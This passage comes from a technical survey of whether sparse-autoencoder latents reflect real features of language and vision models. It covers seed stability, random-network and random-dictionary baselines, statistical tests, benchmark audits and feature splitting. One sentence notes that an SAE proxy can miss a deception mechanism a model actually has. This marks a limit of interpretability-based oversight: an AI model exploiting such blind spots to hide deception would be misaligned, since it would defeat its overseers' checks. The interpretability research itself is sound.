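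Millière (2026) accepted much of the real-patterns account but thought Futrell and Mahowald expected too little from research on mechanisms, which he believed could show exactly which algorithms models use for linguistic tasks. Futrell and Mahowald replied that the results will probably be less clean than he hopes. Researchers can intervene on one part of a network and show that related constructions share it, but the network is unlikely to contain a tidy copy of a textbook algorithm, and a sufficiently flexible method can find structure that isn't there. They also argued that if linguistic competence required a circuit that computed some function exactly, brains would lack it too.

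Both sides favour the same experiments but expect different things from them. On Millière's view, researchers could still replace a useful pattern with the mechanism behind it. Futrell and Mahowald think researchers may have to accept "shades of gray" about which algorithms are real. If that is also true of features, the question "Is this latent real?" may have no yes-or-no answer, even with complete knowledge of the weights.

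### Variables that do not add up to the activation

Another intermediate position keeps more of realism. A feature could be a variable that the network really uses without being a part of the activation. The argument for this starts by separating three assumptions that researchers often make together:

1. A feature's value on any one input is a single number.
2. One can read this value linearly, by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction.
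3. The activation is the sum of all the features' directions, each multiplied by its value.

The circular representation of the days of the week is a problem for the first assumption. The new argument starts from the first two assumptions and shows that the third doesn't follow from them.

The counterexample is a language model with a feature for each of a thousand animals. Like the drawing network, it stores them in a fifty-dimensional space whose dimensions correspond to attributes. The drawing network's later layers used only the attributes, but in this model some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read furriness to infer that an animal in the room might bother people with allergies. The model also uses the size direction for houses and economies. It therefore uses 1,050 variables, each of which is a single number that can be read linearly.

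A two-dimensional version shows what goes wrong with the third assumption. Let fur be the direction (1, 0), size the direction (0, 1), and bear the direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71). If the activation is also (0.71, 0.71), the bear reading is 1 and the fur and size readings are 0.71 each. Then

1 bear = (0.71, 0.71)

0.71 fur + 0.71 size = (0.71, 0.71)

1 bear + 0.71 fur + 0.71 size = (1.41, 1.41)

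Either of the first two lines describes the activation completely. Putting all three variables into one sum gives twice the activation.

Halving every coefficient corrects the sum, but then the coefficients no longer equal the values that the circuits read. Halving the lengths of the three vectors instead corrects the sum and keeps the coefficients equal to those values. But neither repair gives a sensible account of the circuits. Either way, the circuit for facts about bears gets only 0.5 of its reading from the bear term and 0.25 each from the fur and size terms, so removing the bear term would leave half of the bear reading in place.

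When a model represents a thousand animals, any choice of dictionary makes some circuits look complicated. With a dictionary of animals, the circuit for elephant facts has one input, but a circuit that reads size has a thousand small ones. With a dictionary of attributes, the size circuit becomes simple, but the elephant circuit has fifty inputs. A dictionary that contains both animals and attributes splits every circuit's input between the two sets.

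An SAE trained on this model would probably learn the animals, as it would on the drawing network. Even if the animals met the conditions of Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, the only efficient dictionary would leave out fifty variables that the model uses.

This is a thought experiment, and its proponent offers no measurements of how often real models are like this. The proponent expects it to be common because a language model seems to contain a great many circuits, which have no obvious need to agree on one set of directions, and suggests starting from the weights instead. If researchers could split the weights into simple circuits (the aim of parameter decomposition), the directions those circuits read and write would reveal both animals and attributes.

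### An elephant apart from its attributes

Critics of the counterexample answered that the model has fifty features, not 1,050. If an elephant is only a combination of size, greyness and so on, then "elephant" is just a name for attributes that tend to occur together. A model with a real elephant feature should be able to represent a tiny, pink, furry elephant. That would require a separate label direction that means "elephant" whatever the other attributes are. On this view an elephant is like the red cube, and a good dictionary should list the properties instead of the object.

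The proponent replies that the model can represent a tiny elephant by adding the tiny direction to the elephant direction. Two directions in fifty dimensions typically overlap by about 0.14, so circuits can still read both with modest interference. The interference is easier to see in two dimensions, where the overlap is much larger. Bear plus fur is (1.71, 0.71), and its fur reading is 1.71 because the bear already contributed 0.71. An especially furry bear therefore has a higher fur reading than either "bear" or "furry" alone, which the proponent considers a natural way for associations to work. The model could also represent tiny elephants as a different species, with its own direction and facts.

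The proponent concedes that the model can't represent an elephant without any attributes, or give all fifty attributes arbitrary values. But some circuits respond specifically to the elephant direction, and anyone who describes these circuits only in terms of attributes will find them very hard to recognise. One could likewise describe any network completely in terms of its individual neurons, but this would seldom help anyone understand it.

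Another critic accepted that the combination is special but denied that it gives the model a notion of an elephant. Further training might teach the model which animals' names score well in Scrabble. An old circuit, which stores the fact that elephants are afraid of mice, would still check for "grey and big and mammal", while a newer circuit might check for "grey and big and mammal and high-scoring". The two circuits would share no element that means "elephant", whereas a label direction would provide one. The proponent answered that the same could happen with a label, since further training might move it slightly to reduce interference and leave the old circuit reading the label's old position. In both cases a good method should report two related but different features.

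The dispute doesn't depend on the label either. One can represent the animals in a hundred dimensions, fifty for attributes and fifty in which each animal has its own random direction, so that each animal has something besides its attributes. Even then, if one circuit reads the whole elephant direction and another reads only size, the two circuits support different dictionaries.

This argument has the same structure as the dispute over bundle theories such as Paul's. Opponents of those theories often want something underneath an object's properties that has them, and the label direction would play that role here. Shiver's puzzle about two identical spheres also has a counterpart, since without labels an elephant and a rabbit with the same fifty values would be the same activation. But Paul doesn't think a chair is less real for being a bundle, so the critics need a further argument to get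 from "an elephant is a combination of attributes" to "there is no elephant".

Bundle theory gives no reason to single out some combinations and ignore others, and the circuits seem to provide one. However, a circuit that reads (0.71, 0.71) also reads fur and size with equal weights. These are two descriptions of the same connections, as they were for the red cube. Every neuron also reads some direction, so a layer of 3,072 neurons reads 3,072 directions. Since many neurons are polysemantic, many of these directions will be mixtures that nobody would want to call features.

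Dennett's criterion can help if we apply it to the connections instead of the activations. Suppose the model stores ten facts about each of its thousand animals, with a separate reading for each fact. Listing the weights by attribute takes 10 × 1,000 × 50 = 500,000 numbers. Defining each animal once takes 50,000 numbers, and pointing each of the 10,000 readings to an animal brings the total to 60,000. If the model stored only one fact about each animal, defining the animals separately would save nothing. So "elephant" belongs in the description of the model when many circuits reuse the same combination of attributes. Whether it belongs is a matter of degree, but it depends on the weights and not on any SAE.

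The variables in the counterexample do fairly well on two of the four tests for real components, since they don't depend on an analyst and circuits respond to them. They fail the separability test because removing everything along the bear direction also changes fur and size. This combination comes closest to Scotus's formal distinction.

The test of priority could still favour one of the sums. The embedding of the token "bear" might be (0.71, 0.71), while the phrase "a big furry animal" might lead one layer to add a vector for size and another to add a vector for fur. The two activations would be equal, but the network would have built only the second from two terms. The counterexample describes which circuits read an activation, but not how the model wrote it. It therefore shows that a network's variables need not add up to its activations, but not that the activations have no parts.

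### Defining features by what they predict and change

Many researchers use a working definition that avoids these questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, defines a feature by its relation to a concept, a unit of information recognisable in different contexts. A feature for a concept is a geometric structure in activation space that meets two conditions. Its activation predicts that the concept is present or that the model will express it, and changing its activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

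"Geometric structure" covers more than directions, so the circle for days of the week and the Arabic latent both qualify. The definition also doesn't require the structure to be a term in a sum. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that activations are sums as part of a separate hypothesis, their strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which directions are the best representation of every concept and activations are approximately sums of these directions. The model with a thousand animals doesn't fit this version because its activation isn't the sum of its features, even though every feature is a direction.

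The definition is easy to apply, but it admits a great deal. Suppose two networks both store bears at (0.71, 0.71). In the first, many circuits read the bear direction. In the second, the only circuits read fur and size separately. The criteria discussed so far treat "bear" as follows:

| Criterion | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| It shortens a list of activations | Yes, if bears are common | Yes, if bears are common |
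| It shortens a list of the connections | Yes | No |
| Some circuit reads it | Yes | No |
| It predicts bears, and changing it changes what the model does about bears | Yes | Yes |

The second network passes the last test because adding the bear direction raises both fur and size, which makes the output more bear-like. A steering experiment could therefore succeed in both networks. Successful prediction and control don't show whether a direction is a variable that the network uses or a combination that happens to move several such variables at once.

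Researchers have found a direction that makes language models more or less likely to refuse requests, but Barez and colleagues warn in their survey that it may be only one of several structures involved in refusal. Successful steering shows that the direction affects refusal, but doesn't show that it is the unique or complete representation of it.

Barez and colleagues return to the question in a section on interpretation and truth. A researcher who calls one feature a "borzoi detector", or one component a "previous-token copier", makes choices that may be subjective, including how detailed an explanation to give. Since several mechanisms can fit the same causal evidence, as Méloux and colleagues found in small networks, Barez and colleagues also ask, without answering, whether we should accept several valid interpretations or expect a single correct one.

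Their position therefore has no fixed place between real and logical composition. A feature in their sense could be a component that an earlier layer wrote, an inseparable variable like "bear", or a description of the whole activation like "giraffe" in the drawing network. Someone who wants to change how often a model refuses may not need to know which of these the refusal direction is.

It matters more when researchers draw conclusions from what they fail to find. Barez and colleagues describe an SAE as a proxy, a simpler model that stands in for part of the original, and point out that a proxy can contain features that the original lacks. It can also miss features that the original has. If researchers search the proxy for a mechanism for deception and find none, they can conclude only that they didn't find one in the proxy. In the thousand-animal model, a dictionary of animals rebuilds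 each activation exactly but has no entry for size, so a proxy could miss a feature even without any reconstruction error.

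## Do the features belong to the network or to the method?

An SAE may contain latents that match nothing in the network, so researchers need a way to tell the network's features from by-products of the method. They can run two checks using only activations. A latent that matches a component of the network should reappear when they repeat the analysis with a new SAE. If the network learned that component, the latent should also be absent when they repeat the analysis on an untrained network.

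Training an SAE more than once is a practical way to test whether its features are independent of the analyst. An SAE's matrices start with random numbers, which are determined by a setting called the seed. The seed has nothing to do with the language model, so a latent that appears with one seed but not another depends partly on the method.

### Repeating the analysis with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that were trained on the same activations in the same order and differed only in their random seed. Latents come in no particular order, so they first matched the latents of one SAE to those of the other using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Suppose latent A in one SAE has a similarity of 0.9 with X and 0.8 with Y in the other,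 while B has 0.85 with X and 0.1 with Y. Pairing A with its best match, X, would leave B with Y, for an average of 0.5. The algorithm instead pairs A with Y and B with X, for an average of 0.825.

They ran the algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder's rows. A latent counted as shared only if it got the same partner in both runs, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

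On one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, two SAEs trained from different seeds shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 latents. The latents fell into two groups, those with a close counterpart in the other SAE and "orphans" whose assigned partner was nearly unrelated. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%. With nine seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell as seeds were added, but the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

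Many orphans are easy to understand. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and scored how well the description predicted where the latent fires. One orphan fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity to it of 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words. Anyone who trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the first latent without knowing it.

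The shared proportion fell when the SAEs had more latents or a larger k, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that the shared proportion also depends on the amount of data. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a complete list of what the model uses.

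Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with larger dictionaries agreed less. This is evidence against one explanation a realist might give, that SAEs disagree because their dictionaries are too small to hold every feature. If a network had 200,000 equally common features and each SAE learned a random 100,000 of them, two SAEs would share only half their latents, even though every latent was real, and larger dictionaries should agree more. Paulo and Belrose instead attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local minima, so training from different starting points ends in different solutions. Realism is still possible, since training can miss features that exist, but we can't tell from a single SAE which of its latents are real.

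In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined individual latents across many more runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the others had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because this matching rule ignores the encoder, and the model, layer and dictionary size also differ.

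Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of latents from the SAE's reconstructions and passed the results to GPT-2. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The two kinds also differ in content. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents but only 11% of those of stable latents. The descriptions of stable latents more often concern phrases and grammatical constructions.

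With more training, the share of unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Their individual directions changed from run to run, but the directions from one run spanned nearly the same region of activation space as those from another, so the latents were not simply noise.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They made each activation by adding eight directions from a list of 100. Eighty of the directions were unrestricted, and the other twenty lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds found the eighty nearly every time, but latents for the twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane was recoverable, but many sets of directions within it describe the data about equally well. So real features can fail the repetition test, at least if they are crowded into a few dimensions. Gerasimov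 and colleagues do not claim that all unstable latents in language models arise this way.

### Two ways to increase agreement

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in vision models. They trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 with different seeds and matched the latents, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.54. This average could mean that about half the directions are identical and the rest unrelated, or that all of them are off by about 57°.

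Their remedy restricts where the dictionary's directions can lie. Each one must be a weighted average of actual activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. There are far too many activations to use them all, so Fel and colleagues first used k-means to reduce them to 32,000 cluster centres. With the centres as the rows of a matrix C, the dictionary is

D = WC + Λ

Training adjusts the weights W and a small correction Λ, while C stays fixed. This version, the relaxed archetypal SAE, raised the average similarity to 0.93. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as the ordinary TopK SAE, explaining 89.3% of their variance against 89.5%.

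However, some of this agreement comes from the method itself. In the published pseudocode, W starts as an identity matrix, so every latent begins as one of the cluster centres. Runs that use the same centres therefore start from the same dictionary, whatever their seed. A stricter test would compute new centres for each run from a different sample of images.

Fel and colleagues also compared their dictionaries with directions that a network certainly uses. The last layer of an image classifier has one vector for each class and scores an image by taking the dot product of each vector with the activation. For each class, they found the most similar direction in the dictionary. With the largest dictionaries, the average similarity rose from 0.17 to 0.56 for the classifier ConvNeXt and from 0.29 to 0.50 for the classifier ViT. This is better evidence for realism than agreement between runs, because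 it involves the network's own weights. But a class vector tends to point towards the typical activation for its class, so a dictionary made of averaged activations has an advantage in this comparison. A direction that matches a class vector could still describe a kind of image, like the giraffe latent, instead of one part of an activation.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, left the directions free and changed three other things:

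1. Latents can take negative values, so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. They call an SAE with only this change AbsTopK.
2. A new term in the loss discourages overlap between latents that are likely to be active together. Adding this gives the identifiable SAE, or iSAE.
3. The encoder refines its answer over five steps instead of computing it in one, which gives the iSAE-ME.

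They also measured whether two SAEs use the same latents on the same input. SAEs with identical dictionaries can still use different latents, because one dictionary can allow several descriptions of an activation, as the three directions 120° apart did for (1, 1). They divided the number of latents active in both SAEs by the number active in at least one. If each SAE has 40 active latents and 23 of them match, the overlap is 23/57, or 0.40.

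| SAE | Similarity of dictionaries, artificial data | Similarity of dictionaries, Pythia 160M | Overlap of active latents, artificial data | Overlap of active latents, Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.813 | 0.113 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.873 | 0.487 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.858 | 0.487 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.797 | 0.997 | 0.375 |

The artificial activations were exact sparse sums of directions from a list of 4,096. Independent runs of the iSAE-ME learned nearly the same dictionary from them and used it the same way, which shows that runs can converge when there are sparse components to find. On Pythia's activations, its runs agreed with each other slightly less than the ordinary TopK SAE's did, even though its reconstruction error was lower (0.148 against 0.166). Most of that reduction in error came from allowing negative values.

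Nelson and colleagues suspect that agreement drops on Pythia because the iSAE-ME is hard to train on real activations. On the abstraction view, it could instead drop because Pythia's activations aren't sparse sums of fixed directions. Their second artificial dataset gives some support to the training explanation. Its true directions form clusters, as related concepts in a language model might, and the overlap of active latents for the iSAE-ME dropped from 0.997 to 0.873. So agreement can fall even when sparse components exist, though this drop was much smaller than the one on Pythia.

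### Why agreement alone does not prove reality

A method can give consistent results because of how it works. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, returns the same directions every time it is run on the same data, even if the data contain noise. Judging methods only by agreement between runs would also favour some that describe the activations less well. In Fel and colleagues' comparison, an older method called convex non-negative matrix factorisation had an average similarity of 0.93 between runs but explained only 55% of the variance. By Gerasimov and colleagues' standard, 81% of the latents of a ReLU SAE on GPT-2 were stable, against 52% for a TopK SAE with about as many active latents, but the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (83% against 89%).

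SAEs can also match because they started from the same random seed. Researchers had reported good matches between SAEs for neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind that the whole collection of SAEs had started from the same seed, so they think the matches probably depended on it.

Even with different seeds and a flexible method, two SAEs may find the same latents because both pick up a regularity in the text. The giraffe latent for the drawing network would presumably reappear across runs, because giraffes are a distinct kind of request. Agreement between seeds rules out the seed as the source of a latent, but the source could still be either the text or the network's computation. To tell which, researchers need a network that processes the same text but hasn't learned from it.

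### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies had all their weights replaced, some kept the trained token embeddings, and others used the model's state before its first training step. These copies are null models because they process text without having learned the computations of a trained model. The control was a trained model that received a new random vector each time a token occurred, so even the same token had a different input each time.

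They then had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and use the descriptions to judge whether each latent fires on highlighted tokens. The scores for trained and random networks were similar, and both were far above those for the control. Several standard measures of an SAE's quality also did not clearly distinguish trained networks from random ones. An understandable latent is therefore not evidence that a network has learned the corresponding feature.

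Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that the input is already in superposition and a random network preserves this structure. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of values and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

One explanation is that random networks preserve sparse structure already in their input. A linear step changes the directions, but the same sparse list still describes the result. Transformer layers contain non-linear steps as well, but in a small example the structure survived these too. The other explanation is that random networks create sparse structure or strengthen what the input had. In the small example, the output points lay more clearly along separate arms than the inputs did. The paper reports some support for both explanations but does not settle which matters more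 in transformers.

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each latent fires on, and here the trained and random networks differed. In trained networks, latents in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks, most latents in every layer fired on only one or a few tokens. So the description scores were similar partly because a latent that fires on a single word is easy to describe.

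These simple latents could still match real components. In a random transformer, as in a trained one, each token's embedding is one of the terms summed in the residual stream. A latent for the word "lion" might correspond to that word's embedding. Using a random transformer as a null model therefore tests whether a component is *learned*, not whether it is real.

Gerasimov and colleagues combined the two checks by training SAEs with different seeds on a random copy of GPT-2. The proportion of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable, although their descriptions could still score well. If the trained GPT-2's stable latents came only from regularities in the text, many should also appear on the random copy, which receives regular text too. They seem to depend on what GPT-2 learned. This is some of the best evidence for realism from activations alone. It is not decisive, because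 a network can learn to make a kind of input more distinct without using that kind as a unit, as the drawing network did with giraffes.

### Dictionaries with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the SAE instead of the language model. They began with artificial 100-dimensional activations, each a sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction.

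When the features had very unequal frequencies, as they probably do in text, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. BatchTopK, a variant that picks the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8 but still explained about two thirds of the variance. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions, even when right directions exist.

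Korznikov and colleagues expect recovery to be even harder in real networks, because their artificial features occur independently and real ones do not. But their test is harder in another way, because its active features interfere with each other more. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so with 19 other features active, the total interference with a feature is about 0.1 × √19, or 0.44 of its own strength. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, even 160 active features would produce interference of only about 0.26 if their directions were random. The recovery rate of 7% to 9% is therefore a reason for caution about reconstruction scores, but it doesn't estimate how many latents in a language model's SAE are real.

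They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with three baselines:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps its random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- The *frozen encoder* keeps the random directions that decide when latents fire, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

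The comparison used four common measures. The first two were explained variance and a score for descriptions of the latents, much like the one used in the study of random transformers. The third, sparse probing, tests whether a single latent can detect a concept such as the language of a text. The fourth was a causal editing test called RAVEL, in which researchers might replace some latents for "Paris" with values from "Tokyo". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

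The soft-frozen decoder came close to full training on most of these measures. On Gemma, it explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for the fully trained SAE, and its descriptions scored 0.88 against 0.90. Its editing score was 0.78, higher than the fully trained SAE's 0.72 to 0.74. The frozen decoder matched full training on sparse probing, with both scoring 0.70 in one comparison, but it explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing. The frozen encoder had similar results on those two measures.

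Calling all three baselines random is somewhat misleading, because the best-performing one, the soft-frozen decoder, can still change a good deal during training. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point lets a direction turn by about 37°. A latent that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, about thirty times the typical similarity between random directions in Gemma's activation space. The encoder is also free to learn. The baseline's success therefore shows that an SAE can score well with directions quite far from any true feature, but it doesn't show that an SAE can score well without learning anything.

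Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen design because they had noticed that an ordinary SAE's loss stops falling early in training, while the dictionary's directions are still close to their random starting values. If this is common, it would also help explain Paulo and Belrose's results, since latents that stay near different starting points will end up different. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a hypothesis.

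### Statistical tests and benchmarks

Random baselines test a whole dictionary at once, but researchers usually want to know about particular latents. Among tens of thousands, some will match any given concept by luck. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this problem with a statistical method called Model-X knockoffs, using film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The paper takes the 512 most active of about 32,000 latents for a layer of Pythia 70M and gives each one a knockoff, an artificial variable with the same pattern of correlations but built without the review labels.

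A classifier then predicted the labels from the 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs together. For each latent, Enkhbayar subtracted the size of the knockoff's weight in the classifier from the size of the latent's own weight. A latent with no connection to sentiment is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so he could estimate how many latents won by luck from how many lost by the same margin. He set the margin so that the expected proportion of false discoveries would be at most 10%. The margin was 0.158, and 129 latents won by at least that much. With 129 selected, the rule allows at most 11 latents to lose by as much.

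Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or misleading correlations. The claim about the rest doesn't follow, because a latent for French text could match a component without predicting whether a review is positive. The method also limits false discoveries but not missed ones. Even the 10% limit on false discoveries depends on assuming that the latents follow a Gaussian distribution, although latents cannot be negative and some are zero on most inputs.

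If its assumptions hold, the method can therefore show that most of the selected latents are associated with a label beyond what the other latents explain, but not that Pythia uses them. A latent with a random direction could also be selected, since Korznikov and colleagues found that such latents can predict concepts as well as trained ones do.

The benchmarks also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the measures in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. He checked whether each measure gives the same score when repeated on one SAE, tracks the true quality of SAEs on artificial data, and can distinguish stages of training. Two measures failed more than one of these checks at their usual settings, and he recommends against using them. The first, targeted probe perturbation, tests whether removing the latents for one class leaves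 other classes unaffected. The second, spurious correlation removal, tests whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue.

Nelson and colleagues had used both measures to compare their SAEs, so those comparisons now mean little. Chanin found a version of sparse probing the most reliable measure he tested, but even it separated variants of the same SAE design poorly. Such an audit can show that a measure is repeatable and responds to known differences in quality, but not that a high-scoring SAE has found a language model's components, because the true features are known only in artificial data.

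### Do the baselines discredit the metrics or the features?

Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. A realist can make the same point. If trained and random dictionaries both score 0.70 on sparse probing, that score is equally likely whether or not the trained latents match components, so it is not evidence for or against realism.

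This reply is logically right, but researchers had treated good scores as a reason to believe that SAEs find the network's features, and anyone who rejects the scores must also give up that reason. The reply also doesn't apply to the artificial experiments, where Korznikov and colleagues compared latents directly with the true features and found that most of the true features were missing.

Some measures do distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones. The frozen decoder did clearly worse on explained variance and editing. It would also fail the repetition test, because two sets of random directions in 2,304 dimensions contain practically no pairs with a similarity as high as 0.7. Stability between seeds is therefore harder to achieve by chance than a good description or probing score, and about half of the GPT-2 latents are stable. A combined standard would require latents to reappear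 without a shared starting dictionary, disappear when the weights are random, and beat a frozen decoder on a measure that has passed an audit.

### Results that would favour each view

The case for realism would gain most if SAEs trained on a language model's activations with different seeds and encoders converged as closely as the iSAE-ME did on artificial activations. They would have to agree on which latents are active as well as on the directions, and leave almost no reconstruction error. It would also help if the recurring latents responded to more than single tokens and were absent from random copies of the model.

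The abstraction view would gain support if several dictionaries described the same activations equally well, with the same sparsity and very little error, but contained different features. Poor training could not explain the differences, and the activations would not determine a single set of components. The view would also gain support if researchers found better ways to train SAEs on random networks and most stable latents then appeared there too, because those latents would reflect the text more than anything the model had learned.

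If groups of latents spanned the same subspaces across training runs, but the directions within those subspaces changed, the evidence would favour multidimensional components, as Engels and colleagues propose for the days of the week. Gerasimov and colleagues' results already suggest this for some unstable latents. One could test it by training many SAEs on a layer known to contain a circle and checking whether the latents in every run span the same plane but point in different directions within it.

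## Do features divide into smaller features?

If latents matched the basic parts of activations, a larger dictionary would keep the latents of a smaller one and add others the smaller one had no room for. In practice, enlarging a dictionary often splits latents into narrower ones. In a 512-latent SAE, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose. In a 16,384-latent SAE, they found one for "the" in texts about complex analysis and another for "the" in texts about topology and abstract algebra.

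Bricken and colleagues thought that the model itself might have a great many fine-grained features, which a small dictionary summarises. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, suggests instead that the model may have separate features for "the", for mathematical prose and for topology, while the larger SAE has learned latents for their combinations. Larger dictionaries would then be moving away from the parts of an activation, rather than closer to them as they would be if Bricken and colleagues are right.

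A latent that divides could still be a real part, just as a hand is a real part of a body even though it has fingers. But it wouldn't be a basic part, and if where division stops depends on the size of the dictionary, it depends on the researcher's choice rather than on the network.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides further). They trained eight SAEs, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents, on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2.

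SAE stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding a latent from a larger SAE and measuring the change in squared reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked, and it is called a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already covered that information and now counts it twice. The added latent is then called a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace similar latents in the smaller SAE.

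Leask and colleagues sorted latents by direction because there were too many combinations to test. On GPT-2, a latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that were novel relative to the SAE with 768, and adding them all to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of these novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. The smaller SAE's error is 2.70 on inputs where this latent doesn't fire and 3.29 on inputs where it does. The larger SAE's error rises less, from 2.23 to 2.52.

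Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain most novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the threshold. (This rule is looser than Paulo and Belrose's, because several latents may share one counterpart.)

Leask and colleagues turned each SAE into the next larger one in small steps, from 768 latents up to 12,288, by adding the novel latents and then swapping the reconstruction latents. The same procedure worked between two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, although they had to lower the threshold to 0.4.

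A realist can easily accept that small dictionaries are incomplete, since a short list of parts leaves some out. A realist has more trouble explaining the reconstruction latents, some of which closely resembled several latents of the smaller SAE at once. The larger SAE therefore seemed to have merged latents as well as split them.

### The Einstein latent

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained SAEs on the dictionary of another SAE. Such a meta-SAE treats each dictionary direction as an activation and reconstructs it from a smaller set of meta-latents. They applied one with 2,304 meta-latents to the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, and it used about four meta-latents per direction.

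A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby involved meta-latents for sports, Ireland and words that start with R. A latent for the Android operating system involved meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

The language model GPT-4o-mini then read descriptions of each latent's meta-latents and tried to pick the latent's own description from five candidates. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also pointed in much the same directions as the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, and replacing them with those latents' directions made the meta-SAE only slightly worse. Many latents in the large SAE are therefore roughly sums of latents that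 a small SAE finds.

Any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways, so splitting the Einstein direction proves nothing by itself. The evidence is that a single list of 2,304 directions can be used to approximate all 49,152. If both sets were random, the best four from the list would account for only about 5% of the variance in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, whereas the meta-SAE accounted for 55%.

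The other 45% is still unexplained. Some of it could be a component specific to Einstein, like the label direction that critics wanted for elephants in the thousand-animal model. The network may also use a composite direction, as some circuits in that model used the elephant direction. The meta-SAE is therefore good evidence that "Einstein" is not a basic direction, but it doesn't show whether GPT-2 has a variable for Einstein.

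### Why a sparsity objective merges "red" and "triangle"

Leask and colleagues explain the merging with the same reasoning as in the earlier red cube example. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, an SAE with six latents needs two for every image, one for the colour and one for the shape. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "red triangle", and needs only one per image.

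An encoder can carry this out easily. Let r be 1 if an image is red and t be 1 if it shows a triangle, and let each be 0 otherwise. Three latents are enough:

- red without a triangle: ReLU(r − t)
- a triangle that is not red: ReLU(t − r)
- a red triangle: ReLU(r + t − 1)

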